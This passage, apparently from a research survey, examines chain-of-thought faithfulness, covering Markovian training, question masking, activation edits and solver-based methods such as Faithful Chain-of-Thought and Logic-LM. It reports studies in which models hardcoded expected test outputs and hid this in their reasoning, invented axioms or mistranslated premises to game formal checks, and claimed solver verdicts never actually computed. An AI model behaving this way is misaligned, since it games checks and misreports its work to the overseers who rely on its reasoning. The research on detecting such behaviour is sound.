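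Most of this extra fragility follows from the design. If the text is deleted, the matched model can still use the question, but the Markovian model has no other input. The test confirms that the Markovian model answers without access to the question, but it is weak evidence that the text contains reasoning.

On ARC-Challenge, cutting text from the beginning of the reasoning lowered the Markovian model's score by 43.9 points more than the matched model's, while cutting from the end lowered it by only 6.9 points more. The model may be stating its answer early and justifying it afterwards, although an opening that restates the question would produce the same pattern.

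### Private codes and copied answers

A text could give the predictor the right answer and still be a poor explanation, either because it contains a private code or because it simply states the answer.

The best evidence against a private code is that other models can use the texts. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its texts also made the right answers more probable for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Like Holvoet's independent predictor, these models could not have learned a private code in training, so a code is unlikely to carry most of the information. A small private signal could still accompany ordinary sentences.

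Transfer is no evidence against a copied answer, because any reader can use one. One of the trained model's addition texts includes "The answer is 761". The length limit doesn't prevent this, because the answers are much shorter than the texts. The limit would prevent copying in the Wikipedia experiment, where the model had 50 tokens to prepare for predicting the next 100.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, show how much a stated answer can contribute. They gave weaker models a question together with a growing portion of a stronger model's reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came only once the reasoning had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% of first successes came before that point. A Markovian predictor also has to answer immediately,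 so on mathematics it probably often reads off an answer already stated in the text.

The result was different on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where 64.4% of the first successes under immediate answering came before the reasoning had stated the answer. The weaker models seem to have relied heavily on their own knowledge. This may help explain why removing the question hurts performance so much on MMLU, since a predictor without the question has less to apply its knowledge to.

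Viteri and colleagues argue that a stated answer is harmless if the model had to work it out in the text. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't solve a hard problem while reading the question. Mehrafarin and colleagues' figures support this for GSM8K, where Llama solved only 8.7% of the problems when told to answer without showing steps.

The argument is weaker for questions that a model can answer quickly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple way to look for an early answer to yes-or-no questions. The method records the model's internal state just before it starts reasoning, averages the states that precede a "yes" and those that precede a "no", and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. The position of the model's state along this direction then predicts its eventual answer to a new question. According to *Committed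 Before Reasoning* (2026), such predictions have reached an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, and pushing the internal state along the direction flipped the answer in over half of cases.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that reading an answer from a model's internal state doesn't show when the model committed to it. The flipped answers are stronger evidence because they show that the early state can influence the outcome.

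If a model does settle on its answer that early, it can write a text that justifies that answer and earn the same reward. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely in practice. They claim only that their texts are informative, meaning sufficient to predict the answer, and explicitly do not claim that they are fully faithful. In an earlier abstract of the work, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, they made the stronger claim that a model that can predict what comes next must have used the text to understand its context. That is true of the predictor, but the model that writes the text can see the whole question.

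### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide the problem into three conditions. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** H(*A* | *C*) is low. Someone who knows the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. For someone who knows the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer.
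- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

Suppose a prompt asks for 12 × 15 and adds that a professor guessed 190. If the model writes only that it will multiply carefully, the reasoning is not sufficient. If it works out 180 but answers 190, the reasoning is incomplete, because the professor's guess affected the answer without appearing in the text. If it works out 180 but would have answered 180 whatever it wrote, the reasoning is not necessary.

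Markovian training enforces completeness by removing the prompt from the predictor's input, and it rewards sufficiency directly. The reasoning text is then the only input, so it is necessary to the extent that the predictor uses it. A faithful chain of thought must meet all three conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the text shows how the model reached its answer, because the bare text "The answer is 180" can meet them.

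Jia and colleagues use these conditions to train models that can still see the question when they answer. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. Another method stops the answer from attending to the prompt during those updates. Neither method guarantees that the answer depends on the reasoning alone, because the finished model can still use the prompt directly. However, CoT Gradient did not visibly reduce accuracy when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems.

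These methods mainly improve disclosure. In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Every version learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the table in their reasoning. After CoT Gradient training they nearly always did, according to a language model that judged the texts, but they still cheated. On mathematics problems with a wrong hint added, models from both kinds of training followed the hint about equally often. When models trained with CoT Gradient followed it, their reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time.

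One disclosure measure checks whether the table's code appears in the reasoning. A model can therefore score well by drafting its final program there, which is close to copying the answer into the text. Such a draft would still help a reviewer catch the cheating.

### Masking the question

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, let the model use the question while it reasons and then hide it. They first fine-tune the model on ordinary examples and three altered kinds:

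- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer
- a question with a misleading remark attached, but the original reasoning and answer
- the original reasoning and answer with no question

On the altered examples, the model is trained only to give the answer that the reasoning supports. When the model is used, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the question. In multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question so that the model can still identify the statement it is judging.

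Across three models and four datasets, accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the best alternative method in each case. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.8%, up from 86.2% before the changes. Replacing its reasoning with dots changed 62.4% of its answers, compared with 13.6% before.

However, masking the question is weaker than deleting it. The model computes an internal state for every reasoning token while it still has access to the question, and it can use those states when it answers. Wang and colleagues accept that the mask doesn't remove information about the question from these states.

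Mehrafarin and colleagues' main experiment suggests these states can hold much more than the words show. They copied the internal state of a single reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question without reasoning. For 99.5% of GSM8K questions, at least one copy led Llama to the right answer, including many where its written reasoning had failed. This was a lenient test, because the researchers tried every token at about half of the network's layers. But when they replaced the successful states with random ones of the same size, only 20.7% still worked. A Markovian predictor doesn't receive these states, because it processes the text afresh without the question.

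Actually deleting the question might not have lowered CASE's accuracy much. When Wang and colleagues removed the question and had the model answer from the reasoning text alone, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.6% on ARC-Challenge and from 94.4% to 93.8% on ARC-Easy. They prefer the mask partly because it did better on their faithfulness tests. In one test, they changed the question but kept the reasoning, and the answer changed in 18.0% of cases with deletion and 0.8% with the mask. The 18.0% figure is puzzling, because a model that never receives the question can't respond to a change in it. The answer options, the prompt format or random variation may explain it.

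*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter mask. The model works through a long text in chunks and carries information between them in special tokens called registers. During part of training, the mask blocks both direct access to the prompt and indirect access through registers that attend to it.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

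The usual causal test of a chain of thought is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this test with one that changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They gave Qwen3 4B lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that required two to six lookups. The model had to write down the result of each lookup.

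For the text test, they replaced one of these results with a different name and had the model continue. For the activation test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step with those from a run that had produced the different name. Both tests counted a change only if the model switched to the answer that the new name implied. The text test changed 88.2% of answers and the activation test 76.9%. On matched cases, the rate for the text test was 11.4 points higher. This gap was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for those requiring two lookups, and shrank to 6.6 points for those requiring six.

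They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's answer depends on its own reasoning. A model may follow an edited step because it reads the new words, even if it would not have relied on the step it wrote itself. Some of the gap may instead come from the activation test missing real dependence. Changing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt should change nearly every answer, but it changed only 83%. The study also covers only artificial lookups and two small models. The smaller one, Qwen3 1.7B, depended much less on its stated steps as the questions grew longer, with the activation test's rate falling from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six.

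Automatic tests that delete reasoning steps also have problems. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several such measures with people's judgments on 633 chains of thought. The measures were moderately informative when the final answer was right, but none was detectably better than chance when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer would most want to know whether to trust the reasoning.

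The mismatch between editing text and editing activations matters less for the Markovian predictor, which is supposed to read the text from scratch. Editing the text is therefore a fair test of how the predictor reaches its answer. This test can't show whether the model had already chosen that answer before writing the text. Testing that would require changing the activations while the model still has the question.

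## Turning the question into a program and running it: Faithful Chain-of-Thought

A Markovian predictor is still a neural network, so people can read the text it receives but can't see how it gets from that text to the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the predictor with ordinary software. A language model translates the question into a program, and an interpreter or solver runs it to get the answer.

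### From word problem to program

The model needs no further training, only a prompt with six to ten worked examples. It breaks each new question into sub-questions in plain English and writes code to answer them. Beside each sub-question, the model notes which earlier sub-questions this one depends on and which words in the original question support it. The sub-questions and notes are code comments, which the interpreter skips.

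One GSM8K problem concerns Martin, who will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. How far apart will his weight be under the two options after five weeks? A correct translation could look like this:

| Sub-question (comment) | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How does his weight change each week on Cheerios? | cheerios = −1.25 | −1.25 |
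| How does it change each week on donuts? | donuts = 1.75 | 1.75 |
| How many weeks pass? | weeks = 5 | 5 |
| What is the total change on Cheerios? | cheerios_total = cheerios × weeks | −6.25 |
| What is the total change on donuts? | donuts_total = donuts × weeks | 8.75 |
| What is the difference? | answer = donuts_total − cheerios_total | 15 |

The language model writes the first two columns, and the interpreter computes the third.

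The program the model actually wrote for this problem lacked the minus sign. It stored the weekly loss as 1.25, multiplied both numbers by five and subtracted 6.25 from 8.75, which gives 2.5 instead of 15. The program ran without an error and shows exactly how the system arrived at 2.5, so it explains the calculation faithfully, even though the calculation was for a different question.

### What the interpreter guarantees

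This is the strongest guarantee for the second stage of the designs covered so far. People wrote the interpreter's rules in advance, and the same program always gives the same result. The interpreter was never trained with the language model, so the two can't develop hidden meanings for the program's words. Renaming "cheerios" to "x7" throughout would not change the answer, but adding the missing minus sign would change it from 2.5 to 15, which anyone can check by hand.

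The guarantee doesn't cover how the language model produced the program. Lyu and colleagues state that they don't claim the translation stage is interpretable. The model could compute an answer while reading the question and then write a program that outputs it, even one as short as "answer = 15".

One of their experiments suggests that this was uncommon on arithmetic with the models of the time. When they removed the interpreter and had the model state the answer after writing its program, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. A model that can't work out the answer even after writing the program probably didn't know the answer beforehand. On SayCan, where a kitchen robot has to plan its actions, removing the solver made almost no difference (89.3% with it, 90.3% without), so the experiment offers no such reassurance for planning.

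### Accuracy against ordinary chains of thought

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten datasets. The average relative gain was 6.3% on mathematical word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships from a story. The family task suits a solver because it mostly involves applying fixed rules, such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson".

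The table compares the method's best results, from Codex or GPT-4, with the best earlier results from prompting.

| Task | Earlier best | Faithful Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| SayCan, robot planning | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| CLUTRR, family relationships | 50.9% | 71.9% |
| StrategyQA, questions needing several facts | 81.6% | 65.2% |

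The table doesn't isolate the effect of running a program, because the underlying models often differ. Comparisons within one model can also mislead. Lyu and colleagues measured only 64.9% on GSM8K for GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought, which makes the gain from Faithful Chain-of-Thought look like 30 points. OpenAI had reported 92.0% for the same model, so a gain of three points is more realistic.

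The method clearly fails on StrategyQA, where questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" require the model to find the relevant facts itself. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that an ordinary chain of thought got right and their method got wrong. In 29% of them the program was invalid, and in 24% the model generated sub-questions endlessly. For example, when asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, the model placed them in the Andes, the Andes in South America, and eventually the universe in the "Multiverse" and the "Omniverse".

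### Logic-LM and programs that fail to run

The program for Martin's breakfast lists every step of the calculation. Logic puzzles are harder to write that way, because solving them may involve trying out several cases. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, therefore had the language model write down only the facts and rules and left the steps to a solver. In one example, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it, and has not downloaded "Black Mirror", which is a Netflix show. GPT-4 turned the first rule into:

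∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))

From this and the other formulas, the solver concluded that "Black Mirror" is not popular.

Logic-LM has four solvers, one for each type of problem: a rule engine, a theorem prover, a constraint solver, and Z3, a Microsoft tool that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true. If a solver returns an error, the system can send the error message back to the language model for a correction. If the formulas still don't run, the system answers with an ordinary chain of thought. The table shows GPT-4's results before any corrections.

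| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Formulas that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, deductions about invented creatures | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| ProofWriter, deductions that may have no answer | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO, logic problems written by experts | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction, putting objects in order | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| AR-LSAT, law-school entrance puzzles | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

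On the law-school puzzles, about two-thirds of Logic-LM's answers came from the fallback, so the interpreter's guarantee did not apply to them. Anyone using such a system would need to know whether the interpreter or the fallback produced each answer. On PrOntoQA, every set of formulas ran, but Logic-LM was still more than 15 points less accurate than the chain of thought, almost certainly because of mistranslations.

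Pan and colleagues point out that a valid formula isn't necessarily correct, and error messages don't help when a formula runs but is wrong. On the law-school puzzles, corrections raised the share of runnable formulas from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy among them fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

### Mistranslations in 2026

Most remaining errors now seem to be silent. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sorted failures by whether the generated code ran. In first-order logic, the language of the Karen formula, the code ran but gave the wrong answer in most failures. In planning, the code ran but described the wrong problem in every failure by the commercially hosted models. The share of silent failures was lower for constraint problems, at 39.1%. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) likewise traces wrong answers on combinatorial problems to the translation,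 because the solvers are sound.

A small translation error can change the solver's answer. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had to translate "Jompuses are small". It should have written that anything that is a jompus is small, but it wrote that if anything is a jompus, then an object named "Jompus" is small. The solver therefore couldn't use the rule to conclude that Alex, a jompus, was small, and it returned "unknown" instead of "false".

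*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that parsers and theorem provers can't detect such errors because the formulas obey the grammar. Researchers usually infer them from wrong final answers, which a user without an answer key can't do. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks for them more directly. It converts a reference analysis of each sentence's meaning into a formula by fixed rules, then uses Z3 to test whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent. The user then has to trust the reference analysis instead of the language model.

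Some errors look less accidental. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Models rarely gamed the task when they wrote the translation and the proof together. When they wrote them in separate stages, GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways that went undetected. An invented axiom can make almost any verdict provable, so a model can use one to get the solver to confirm an answer it has already chosen. However, the axiom appears in the program, where a careful reader can find it.

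The solver also has to actually run. In the legal-reasoning tests of *Know Your Limits* (2026), models gave verdicts of "entailment" or "contradiction" as if a solver had derived them, but running the formulas gave "neutral".

### Whether stronger models still need a solver

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o. The solver column gives the best result from Python or Prolog, a logic-programming language.

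| Task | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with one input hidden and the answer given | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School mathematics with numbers of up to seven digits | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Zebra puzzles (who lives in which house?) | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank, conclusions from facts in ordinary sentences | 81.8% | 27.4% |

They conclude that a solver helps when a problem states nearly everything explicitly but requires a large search. Zebra puzzles qualify because every clue is explicit and the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with each extra house. The EntailmentBank result probably makes translation look harder than it is, because the model wrote Prolog without an example. On the Zebra puzzles, one example raised Prolog's accuracy from 28.9% to 58.8%.

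GPT-4o is now an old model, but Logic-LM still scored higher when Wang and colleagues reran the comparison with GPT-5.4. It scored 95.0% against 87.1% on ProofWriter, 88.7% against 76.6% on LogicalDeduction, and 76.4% against 74.5% on FOLIO, where the lead was only about four of the 200 problems. But the researchers capped outputs at 1,000 tokens, which may cut a long chain of thought short, so the solver's advantage could shrink or disappear with a higher limit. Logic-LM also took about 36% longer to run across the four models they tested.

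GPT-5.4 got 97.0% on PrOntoQA without writing any reasoning. So on easy logic problems, we can no longer argue that the model probably didn't know the answer before writing its program. That argument was plausible for Codex on arithmetic.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) chooses a solver for each problem rather than one for each dataset. Using Llama 3.3 70B, it reports 57.9% on the law-school puzzles, well above Logic-LM's 43.0%. However, its comparison figures for Logic-LM and chain of thought are identical to the 2023 GPT-4 results, so they don't show how the methods compare on current models.

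### Comments that people read and the interpreter skips

The plain-language comments have no effect on a finished program, but they can affect what the model writes next. When Lyu and colleagues removed them from the examples in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (72.3% with comments, 72.8% without), but accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 58.9% to 9.3%. The likely reason is that the model had seen plenty of Python in training but not the special notation for family relationships.

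For a reader who can't program, the comments are the explanation, but they don't have to match the code. The program about Martin contains the sub-question "How many weeks are there in 5 weeks?", supported by the fact that a week has seven days, but the line of code below it correctly sets the number to 5. Lyu and colleagues tried rejecting programs whose code didn't use exactly the earlier results listed in the comments, or whose lists were circular. This lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 5.9 points on five mathematics datasets. The comments in a program that passes can still be misleading, because the check covers only which results each step uses.

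Lyu and colleagues expect comments in the code to make errors easier to fix. In their sample of 100 errors on GSM8K, 49 began with a wrong sub-question, which a user could correct without knowing Python. But the correction would take effect only after the language model rewrote the code, and the method's guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover that first stage.

"Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" also reports a study in which people judged explanations that had led to right answers. They considered 92% of the explanations correct for word problems but only 67% for StrategyQA. Most of the judges were crowd workers chosen for their programming experience, so the results don't show whether people without that experience could follow the programs.

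With a logic solver, a reader may get the rules and the answer but not the steps between them. Wang and colleagues reconstruct these steps by working forward from the facts or backward from the conclusion. With GPT-5.4 on FOLIO, their system got 78.1% of the answers right, but at most 42.2% of its reconstructed chains were correct throughout.

### Questions that don't fit into code

One could write the scoring rule for the book-holder review as a program. The interpreter would apply it perfectly, but the language model would have to supply the score for sturdiness, and the program wouldn't show where that number came from. The same problem arises when the method answers "Would a pear sink in water?" The model supplies densities of 0.6 for a pear and 1 for water, and the solver only compares them and can't check whether they are correct.

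Much of ordinary language also depends on unstated rules. He and Wang found that models often leave these rules out of the code and struggle with nested clauses and statements about what is possible or necessary. Pan and colleagues add that first-order logic can't easily express every problem, and suggest logics that handle uncertainty. *FLARE* (2024) similarly argues that an external solver rules out approximate reasoning and requires flawless syntax.

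Wang and colleagues' own method partly addresses this problem. When the translated facts contradict each other, it weights each fact by the language model's confidence and keeps the consistent set with the highest total weight. With GPT-5.4, this and their other additions raised accuracy on ProofWriter from Logic-LM's 95.0% to 98.6%. However, the solver may then be using only some of the facts in the question, selected based on the language model's confidence.
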